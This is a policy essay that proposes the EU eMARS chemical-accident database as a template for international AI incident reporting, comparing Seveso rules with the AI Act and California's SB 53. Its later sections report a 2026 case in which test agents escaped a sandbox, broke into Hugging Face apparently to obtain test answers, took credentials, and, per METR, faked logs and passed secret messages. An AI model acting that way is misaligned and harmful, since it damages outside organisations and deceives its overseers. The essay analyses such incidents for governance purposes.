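# The EU major-accident reporting system as a template for international AI incident databases

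## How the EU records chemical accidents, and how AI incidents are recorded now

The European Union keeps a public database of chemical accidents, the Major Accident Reporting System (eMARS). When a serious fire, explosion or toxic release happens at a site that holds large amounts of dangerous substances, the country concerned must report it, and anyone can later read what happened, why, and what the investigators would change. The system dates from 1982. The European Commission describes its purpose as sharing lessons from accidents and near misses so that other plants can avoid similar ones.

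AI has no equivalent of eMARS. When an AI system contributes to harm, the case may be recorded in one of a few public collections, which rely mostly on news reports. A few new laws also require companies to report the most serious cases to an authority, but the public sees little of those reports. eMARS could be a model for an international database of AI incidents, though whether it is a good one depends on what made it work for chemical accidents.

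### The Seveso release and the laws named after it

On Saturday 10 July 1976 a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan, overheated and vented through its relief valve. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides. Staff had stopped a batch partway through because Italian law required the plant to shut for the weekend. Unusually hot steam had heated the upper wall of the reactor, and the operators had no instrument showing the steam's temperature. The mixture began to decompose at about 180°C, some 50 degrees below the temperature that earlier tests had found to be dangerous.

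The cloud drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. It carried up to 30 kilograms of the dioxin TCDD, according to *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, and TCDD is dangerous in microgram doses. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about 37,000 residents were affected. Nobody died immediately, but Wettig and Porter (1999), in *The Seveso II Directive*, count more than 600 people evacuated and as many as 2,000 treated for dioxin poisoning. The company at first refused to admit that any dioxin had escaped, and the evacuation began about two weeks after the release.

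Two years earlier an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people. The two accidents led the European Community, the EU's forerunner, to legislate. After almost three years of negotiation it adopted the first Seveso Directive, formally the *Council Directive of 24 June 1982*. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law. The Community widened the Seveso Directive twice in the 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India and a warehouse fire in Basel that poisoned the Rhine.

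A replacement, Seveso II, followed in 1996. According to Wettig, a Commission official, and Porter, a British safety regulator, the old law applied to individual installations, so a company could escape it by splitting its stocks into smaller units. Seveso II applied to the establishment, meaning the whole area under one operator's control, once the dangerous substances there passed a set quantity. Under the directive's Annex I, the duties for chlorine start at 10 tonnes and increase at 25. Seveso II also required larger sites to run a formal safety management system, because management failings had played a significant part in over 90 per cent of EU accidents since 1982. This is a fair example of how a pattern in accident records can lead to a legal requirement. The current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and took effect in June 2015.

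Major accidents are rare. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) gives a total of over 11,000 sites and an average of under 22 major accidents a year between 2019 and 2022. CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS* records that the Commission's researchers received and analysed reports of 178 major accidents in the database's first ten years, 1984 to 1993. That is about 18 a year, at a time when the Community had ten and later twelve member countries, compared with 27 today.

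*Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) quotes the European Commission crediting the 1982 law with "a significant reduction in the risk of major accidents across the EU". But the Commission is assessing its own legislation, and the raw accident counts cannot show whether it is right, because each directive covered a different range of sites and countries report unevenly. The Commission's *The EU Seveso Directive* reports that the number of major accidents in the database doubled in the single year 2010. The laws plausibly helped, but it is harder to tell how much the database contributed.

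### One report, from plant to reader

Suppose a tank at a Seveso establishment leaks chlorine and several workers go to hospital. The operator must inform the competent authority, the national body that supervises such sites. It must describe the circumstances, name the substance, provide data for assessing the effects, and explain what it is doing to prevent another leak. The authority collects the information it needs for a full analysis, inspecting the site if necessary. It then makes the operator take remedial action and recommends measures for the future.

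The national authority then compares the leak with the criteria in Annex VI of the directive, which lists the consequences that make an accident reportable to the Commission. Wettig and Porter stress that these criteria are narrower than the directive's general definition of a major accident, which determines what operators must report to the authority. National authorities therefore hear about more accidents than the Commission does.

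If the leak qualifies, the country must report it within a year. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lists the report's contents: the date and place, the operator's full name, the circumstances and immediate effects, the emergency measures, and the results of the authority's analysis with its recommendations. The country may send the analysis later if it is not ready, and may hold it back while a court case is under way.

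An official at the authority then fills in an online form. The European Environment Agency's manual for these officials, *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)*, describes its parts, from the accident's profile through substances, causes and consequences to lessons learned. Most parts combine free text with fixed menus. Under causes, the official writes a description and then picks from human, organisational, equipment, external and other factors, each of which opens a more detailed list. Software checks the entries, the country releases the report, and an EU reviewer approves it or sends it back. The European Environment Agency removes the confidential parts before publishing the report. According to its page *About the Industrial Safety site*, the agency took over the database in January 2026 from the Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB), a unit of the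 Commission's research service.

An inspector in another country or an engineer with a similar tank can search the reports and download the results. They cannot see which company had the leak or where it happened, because the Commission fears that blame would discourage honest reports. According to the Commission, the whole process, including investigation, review and translation, takes about three years on average.

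The person who writes the report works for a body with the legal power to enter the site and question the operator, and no step in the reporting process depends on a journalist having noticed the leak.

### Where AI incidents end up

Records of AI incidents depend heavily on journalists. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project whose founder describes its history in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor began work in late 2018 after noticing that the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically recorded their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's. No law then required anyone to report an AI failure, so the project gathered cases that the popular or research press had already covered. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* warns users to treat the collection as a record of "public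 incidents" and not of every failure known to the industry.

Two other collections work similarly. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) covers controversies about AI as well as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) in 2023 and compiles it from news coverage. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, cases in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total.

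These collections have grown quickly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 incidents in the AIID and 905 in AIAAIC as of May 2024, several times the number the chemical database gathered in its first decade. The counts are not directly comparable, though, because an AI entry contains much less information. Anyone may submit an entry to either collection, editors review it, and the evidence is usually whatever the reporters found out. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), entries lack activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it could use. Without these, investigators often struggle to determine why something went wrong.

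Mandatory reporting could fill that gap, and it has begun. The EU's AI Act requires certain AI companies to report what it calls serious incidents to authorities, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to authorities. McGregor points out that both laws cover only the gravest cases and that nobody has yet built the means to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale. Publication is also an open issue. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates how governments handle AI risk, partly by whether official records of specific incidents have appeared since 2024.

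Public records of AI incidents contain little inside information, and the public has little access to the official records. eMARS reports, by contrast, are official records that are later made public.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The collections also disagree about what they are collecting. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set the definitions side by side. For the OECD, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

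- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event counts as an AI incident only if the harm has happened. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

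If a hospital program that recommends drug doses sometimes multiplies them by ten, the fault is a hazard from the day the hospital installs the program. If a nurse spots a wrong dose before giving it, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the dose and falls ill, that is an incident.

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It would therefore count the nurse's catch as an incident, while the OECD's definition would class it as a hazard. Because the harm need only be "alleged", editors can record a case before anyone has proved that the AI was responsible. AIAAIC's definition requires the event to be sudden and to have become public, so it excludes a failure that a company keeps quiet.

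The term "near miss" is somewhat loose in chemical safety too. In eMARS, it covers any event at an EU site that falls short of a major accident, including a leak that did some harm. Under Annex VI of the EU directive, countries should report such events when they are of particular technical interest, but each country judges which events qualify.

### Arguing from one field to another

People who write about AI incident reporting have long borrowed ideas from older industries, mostly aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) points to the American aviation databases and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the event reports that US nuclear plants file with their regulator. McGregor adds the reporting of drug side effects and dangerous consumer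 products. A search in December 2026 found no published proposal to copy eMARS, which is a little surprising because eMARS already does across borders what an international AI database would have to do.

McGregor's case from aviation is typical of the genre. Flying became very safe because the industry committed itself to learning from every failure. AI companies have no shared record of theirs, and each product team starts from zero. So AI needs such a record. Put in terms of eMARS, and with the hidden steps written out, the argument runs:

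1. A feature of the reporting system worked in chemical safety.
2. It worked because certain conditions held there.
3. Those conditions hold for AI.
4. So the feature should work for AI.

The argument for using the EU system as a template for AI incident databases has to be made separately for each feature, because it may hold for one and fail for another. A legal duty to report requires someone who can be held to it, and a shared list of causes requires investigators who can find the cause of an incident.

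A feature that worked for chemical accidents may not work for AI if its success depended on something else. The Seveso directives did far more than collect reports. Operators had to notify the authority of their chemical stocks and write an accident-prevention policy, inspectors visited sites, and the authority had to close any site whose safety measures were seriously deficient. If chemical plants have become safer, the inspections may have contributed more than the database, in which case a government that copied only the database would improve safety little. Some conditions are also easy to overlook because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, a report on a chlorine leak is useful abroad partly because chlorine behaves the same way in every country.

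Borrowing from other industries can also go wrong because AI is different. Chemical regulators know where the dangerous sites are because operators must declare them. A general-purpose AI model can be used almost anywhere, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that its harms may vary widely in form, in setting and in whom they affect. McGregor argues that aviation reporting works because people trust that the system exists to prevent a repeat and not to punish them. This weakens the comparison with aviation, since AI companies have reason to expect the opposite. If they wrote a candid account of a harm, a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make them hand it over.

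The feature might still work for AI if a step in the argument is false, but there is one less reason to expect it to. A substitute for the missing condition sometimes exists. For example, no regulator could list every place where a chatbot gives medical advice, but it could list the few companies that train the most capable models, and California's law puts its reporting duty on companies of that kind. The feature could also fail even if every step is true, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient.

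## The legal duty to report

Seveso III does not impose a single duty to report accidents. It imposes several, on different bodies, and a report reaches the database only because each body owes something to the next. The text of the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), sets out four:

1. The operator must inform the competent authority as soon as practicable, and must correct its account if new facts emerge (Article 16).
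2. The authority must investigate and make recommendations (Article 17).
3. The member state must report a qualifying accident to the European Commission within a year (Article 18).
4. The Commission must keep the database, circulate the reports quickly to the authorities of every member state, and publish whatever is not confidential (Article 21).

The legal duty to report makes it hard to keep an accident out of the record. The authority must investigate a leak even if the operator plays it down, and the government must report the case to the Commission even if officials find it embarrassing. The Commission can take a government to the EU's court for neglecting the directive. In 2025 it had six proceedings open against countries that had written the directive into national law incorrectly, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and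 the Council* (2025).

The duties to inform the public are separate and do not produce a report in eMARS. Most of them apply before any accident. The public must always be able to look up a site's name, activity, dangerous substances and last inspection date, and people living near the larger sites must receive safety instructions at least every five years. After an accident, the authority must tell the people likely to be affected. The difference between informing the public and reporting matters for AI because companies often disclose incidents in blog posts, which inform the public but include only what the author chooses, and no authority has to check them.

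### Knowing who must report

Under Seveso, the authorities know which companies must report accidents before one happens. An operator must notify the authority before it starts building or operating a site. The notification gives the operator's name and address, the person in charge, the substances and their quantities, the activity, and anything nearby that could make an accident worse. The operator must also notify the authority of significant changes in advance. Governments pass the names, addresses and activities to the Commission, which keeps its own list.

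That list held 11,059 establishments in 2022, about a third of them in Germany. The directive covers establishments because of what they store, so the list includes many that are not chemical factories. Power generation and supply accounted for 15 per cent, fuel storage for 11 per cent, and wholesale and retail for 9 per cent.

Inspectors should visit the larger sites every year and the others every three years, unless the authority plans its visits around a systematic assessment of the hazards. Between 2019 and 2022, authorities inspected 65 per cent of the larger sites at least annually and 86 per cent of the smaller ones at least every three years. Authorities must not make these visits conditional on the operator having sent in a report. Inspectors must also look into serious accidents, near misses and serious complaints as soon as possible, and operators must give them all necessary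 help.

Each country sets its own penalties, which the directive requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Closure is the stronger threat. The authority that receives an operator's accident reports can also order its plant to close, even when the operator has merely failed to file required information on time. Nine countries closed 67 establishments between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Those closures were for poor safety measures, so they aren't evidence of how often authorities punish operators for failing to report.

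Chemical accidents are also hard to hide, because a fire draws firefighters to the site. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the clearest traces may be in the logs of the company that was running the agent.

### The duties in AI law

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) that the Commission judges to carry systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

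Article 55 gives no number of days. The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises them:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

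The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing or built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text, generally gives them 15 days to report an incident after they or the business using the system become aware of it. They have ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

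In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put similar duties on the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, Article 16 | Operator of the site | National competent authority | As soon as practicable | Set by each country; possible closure |
| Seveso III, Article 18 | Member state | European Commission | Within one year | Commission can go to the EU's court |
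| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by each country |
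| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most capable models | A state office | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

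The AI deadlines serve a different purpose from the much longer chemical ones. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) puts early warning first among the aims of reporting, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns soon enough to act. Seveso's one-year limit applies to the later report, which is supposed to explain what happened. A company can warn authorities within two days of learning about a failure, but it can rarely explain the failure that soon.

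The AI laws also rely more than Seveso does on the company's own account. Under Article 73, the provider investigates the incident and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later search for the causes. The Code has the company write the root cause analysis, a task Seveso gives to the competent authority.

On the likeliest reading, Article 73 is in force but binds almost nobody, because no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and amendments made that July postponed only certain parts. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 73 is not among them. But the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according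 to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Even after those dates, the duty will miss many systems. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on sale only if its maker significantly changes the design, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Seveso III, by contrast, gave existing sites a year to notify the authorities and then treated them much like new ones. More basically, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would receive Article 73 reports when the Forum reviewed progress in 2026. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on the article, which was due in August 2025.

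### Enforcement so far

Article 55 is the reporting duty with some enforcement behind it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which partly substitutes for inspections because an employee may know about an incident that the company has not disclosed.

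The office then turned to two incidents from the summer. During tests, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a press report that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates those requests to October, so they may be a later round than the August ones. The office wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

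On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and both breaches happened during testing. But Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. act legal also says the Code's reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including the time before release.

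Seveso's exclusions cover military sites, pipelines and most transport, among other things, but not research. A laboratory holding ten tonnes of chlorine is an establishment even if it never sells anything, because the duties come from holding the dangerous substance. Much of the AI Act instead ties duties to putting a product on the market. This seems like the wrong trigger for AI, or at least an incomplete one, because a model can break into somebody's computers before any customer has used it.

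The companies' reporting so far suggests that the duty is unclear. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. In another case, which the press called "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had been in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

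### Would voluntary reporting work better?

There is a reasonable case for making reporting voluntary. A company that expects a fine will have its lawyers write the report, and engineers elsewhere will learn very little from it. Voluntary schemes can also collect small failures that no law would make reportable. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and people who cite aviation as a model for AI usually have this candour in mind. A legal duty must also define which AI failures to report, and nobody is sure yet which ones matter most. A voluntary scheme can change its reporting form quickly.

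The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their breaches, and both now face possible investigations. The Commission maintains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. Another company could reasonably conclude that it would be better off not disclosing a breach.

A legal duty to report puts the heaviest burden on the most honest companies when regulators have no independent way to discover incidents, because other companies can then safely say nothing. Silence is riskier at a Seveso site, where inspectors come anyway and an accident may be visible from the road. Making reporting voluntary would not remove the burden on honest companies. They would still attract lawsuits and bad press, while competitors that stayed quiet would no longer be breaking the law.

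Under Seveso, countries choose whether to report near misses, which gives some evidence of what a voluntary scheme would collect. For 2019 to 2022, eMARS had published 24 near misses from the whole EU, against 62 major accidents. Near misses are almost certainly far more common than major accidents, so governments must have left most of them out. Aviation does not really support a purely voluntary scheme either, because American law separately requires aircraft operators to notify investigators of accidents, and pilots' voluntary reports supplement those notifications. AI could copy that arrangement, with a duty to report grave incidents and a protected channel for the rest.

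### Who is the operator?

The Seveso directive defines the operator as whoever operates or controls the site. National law may extend this to whoever holds the decisive power over how the site functions. At a chemical plant the operator is usually one identifiable company, but control of an AI system is often split among several parties.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and someone runs a copy on a rented server to attack a hospital's computers. Under Seveso's definition, the operator is the person running the copy. The authorities have no record of that person, who is unlikely to report their own crime. The AI Act puts the duty to report on the company that released the model. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a company counts as a provider even if it gives the model away. It need not be based in the EU. Open release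 exempts some providers from certain paperwork, but a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows no such exemption for reporting serious incidents.

If the model carries systemic risk, its developer must report the attack, despite knowing almost nothing about it. The developer has no logs from the rented server and may learn of the attack from the news. It also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so an authority has no equivalent of closing an industrial site. The hospital and the server's owner hold far better evidence. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals to report serious attacks, and linking those reports to an AI database would probably achieve more than pressing the developer for facts it doesn't have.

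A different difficulty arises when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a software firm makes a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency, using a model it rents from a large AI lab. An ambulance service buys the program, the program ranks a call about a heart attack as minor, and the patient dies. The ambulance service knows about the death, the software firm knows what instructions it gave the model, and the lab controls the model and may have a record of its output.

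The software firm is the closest to an operator here, because it decided what the program was for and can withdraw it. The lab is more like the maker of a valve that failed in a chemical plant. Once the postponed rules apply, the software firm will have to report the death to the national authority within ten days. The lab may have to report it to the AI Office, if its model carries systemic risk and if it learns of the death. Article 26 will require the ambulance service to alert the software firm and the authorities, but legislators postponed that rule too.

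These reports could easily go to different authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AI Office is the sole supervisor of a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or corporate group made both. In the ambulance case the two companies are separate, so the national authority would supervise the program and the AI Office the model. For an online service, it can also be hard to determine which country's authority should be told about an incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the report goes to the country where the business using the system is located if nobody knows where the incident happened.

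Seveso's Article 17 suggests a remedy by requiring an authority to collect the facts, whoever holds them. An AI equivalent would name one lead authority for each incident and let it obtain records from the ambulance service, the software firm and the lab. The AI Office has made a small start with a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Mätzler mentions this channel alongside the whistleblower tool.

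### The missing duty to pass reports on

When a valve fails, its maker's other customers need to hear about it. In the ambulance case, the lab's other customers need to know too, because its model may be inside thousands of other products, many of them abroad. Unlike the Seveso chain, the AI laws stop before this step.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, much as Seveso's Article 18 does for accidents. But Seveso's Article 21 also obliges the Commission to build a database from the reports, circulate them and publish what it can, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 of the AI Act has an equivalent. California may share its reports with the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary. None of the AI laws in the table requires the authority that receives a report to send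 it to a shared international database. A lab could report a dangerous failure to California on time and in full, and a regulator in Dublin supervising a product built on the same model might never see the report.

The missing rule would require any authority that receives a qualifying report to send an agreed set of facts to the shared file by a fixed date. That date could be months away, as it is under Seveso, because authorities would already have been alerted under the faster deadlines. The duty would fall on governments, so companies would have no extra reports to write.

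Enforcing such a duty internationally would be harder. A member state that ignores Article 18 can be taken to the EU's court, but an international AI database would have no equivalent unless governments agreed to create or accept one. Without such a court, the last step in the reporting chain would be voluntary even if every earlier step were compulsory.

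## Deciding which events count: severity thresholds and near misses

A government that must report accidents to the Commission needs to know which ones. Seveso III settles this mostly with numbers. An event must first be a major accident in the directive's general sense, which turns on danger and not on damage. Seveso II, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), defined a major accident as an event such as a large emission, fire or explosion that leads to "serious danger" to health or the environment, immediate or delayed. Seveso III kept that wording. Annex VI, titled *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, then selects the accidents that countries must report. An accident qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

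| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Dangerous substance | A fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5% of the higher of the two threshold quantities in Annex I |
| Death and injury | One death; six people injured on the site and in hospital for at least 24 hours; or one person from outside the site in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Homes | A dwelling outside the site damaged and unusable |
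| Evacuation or confinement | More than 2 hours, and people multiplied by hours comes to at least 500 |
| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone | More than 2 hours, and people multiplied by hours comes to at least 1,000 |
| Land | Permanent or long-term damage to 0.5 hectares of protected habitat, or 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland |
| Water | Significant or long-term damage to 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, or 2 hectares of delta, coastline or open sea; significant damage to 1 hectare of groundwater |
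| Property | €2 million of damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it |
| Borders | Effects outside the country where the accident happened |

A country must report an accident that forces an evacuation of more than two hours if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500, even if nobody is injured. A fire that forces 200 people out of their homes for three hours counts, because the total is 600. It would still count if they returned after two and a half hours, which makes the total exactly 500. An evacuation of 5,000 people for 90 minutes doesn't count, although the total is 7,500, because it is too short. Any fixed threshold produces a few slightly absurd results like this one, but two officials in different countries who have the same facts will reach the same answer. They can also reach it early, since none of the criteria depends on knowing why the accident happened.

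The substance criterion does not require any harm. For chlorine the higher threshold is 25 tonnes, so a discharge of 1.25 tonnes is enough. For petrol, which is much less dangerous by weight, the discharge must reach 1,250 tonnes. A country must report a chlorine release of that size whether the cloud blows over empty fields or into a school, since the failure at the plant is the same and the wind direction is luck.

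Under the last clause of Annex VI, countries "should" report near misses of technical interest, whereas they "must" report accidents that meet the numerical thresholds.

### The triggers in AI law

AI law mostly waits for harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote both definitions in full, and they compare as follows:

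| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| AI Act | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Partly; breaking the law is itself the outcome |
| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes |
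| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems interprets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident broadly on causation. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and it includes secondary effects. The guidance is narrower on fundamental rights, since according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a company need only report infringements that interfere significantly with those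 rights on a large scale, such as discrimination by a recruitment program. If a biased program unlawfully rejected one applicant, that would probably not count.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident will soon apply outside California, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, define the term in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the definition's bar exceptionally high. It is for catastrophes, but for stolen weights and loss of control a single bodily injury is enough, which is a lower bar than Annex VI's 24 hours in hospital. The problem is that only bodily harm counts in those two categories. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data, the developer would have nothing to report unless the agent had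 also used deception of a kind the definition covers. Annex VI, by contrast, counts damage outside the site from €500,000.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions because it was important but hurt nobody. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reconstructs it from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of the safety filters that normally block such work. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with one restricted connection for installing software. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software that handled this connection, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets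 and took some credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, concluded that the law did not require a report on the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

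The office was on firm ground with three of the four categories, because the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss. The deception category is harder. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three questions and find all of them uncertain:

- Did the models deceive OpenAI? They got past its restrictions and used stolen information in its test, but they may simply have tried every available route.
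- Did this happen outside a test designed to provoke it? Arguably yes, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? Arnold and Llerena think this the hardest to establish, because almost any gain in capability raises the risk somewhat.

They were writing in July. At the end of August METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had given access, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deception than what was public when the state official testified. It doesn't settle the question about catastrophic risk. As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition.

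Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that under SB 53, someone must determine whether a model deceived anyone and how much risk it poses before a report is due, but an authority needs the report to find those things out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener is not neutral, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

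Lawyers disagree more openly about the AI Act. Fischer and Presta write that its definition arguably excludes the break-in, since the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. HSF Kramer is more cautious and says the answer depends on the consequences. In July, Hugging Face was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data. If they had, the fundamental-rights category might apply, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

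The Commission holds that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting them. But neither the Commission's guidance nor the Code can add a fifth harm to the four in the Act's definition. The dispute has not kept this incident from the regulator, because OpenAI notified the AI Office. It matters more for the next company, which may read the definition and decide not to report a breach.

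If Annex VI's criteria for consequences were applied unchanged, whether the break-in qualified would depend largely on how much it cost. Hugging Face had to close the security hole, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators. If this work cost more than €500,000, and if such costs count as damage to property, the break-in would qualify. It would also qualify if it had effects in another country, which the AI Office was still trying to establish in October. The near-miss clause would easily cover the break-in, but it leaves the decision to the government. A criterion like the one for released substances could have settled on the first day whether the break-in qualified.

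### Whether testing is exempt

A second obstacle in Europe concerns whether a model has been released, rather than how much harm it causes. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI's account fits this exclusion, since TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the company blamed the breach chiefly on an internal research model it never released.

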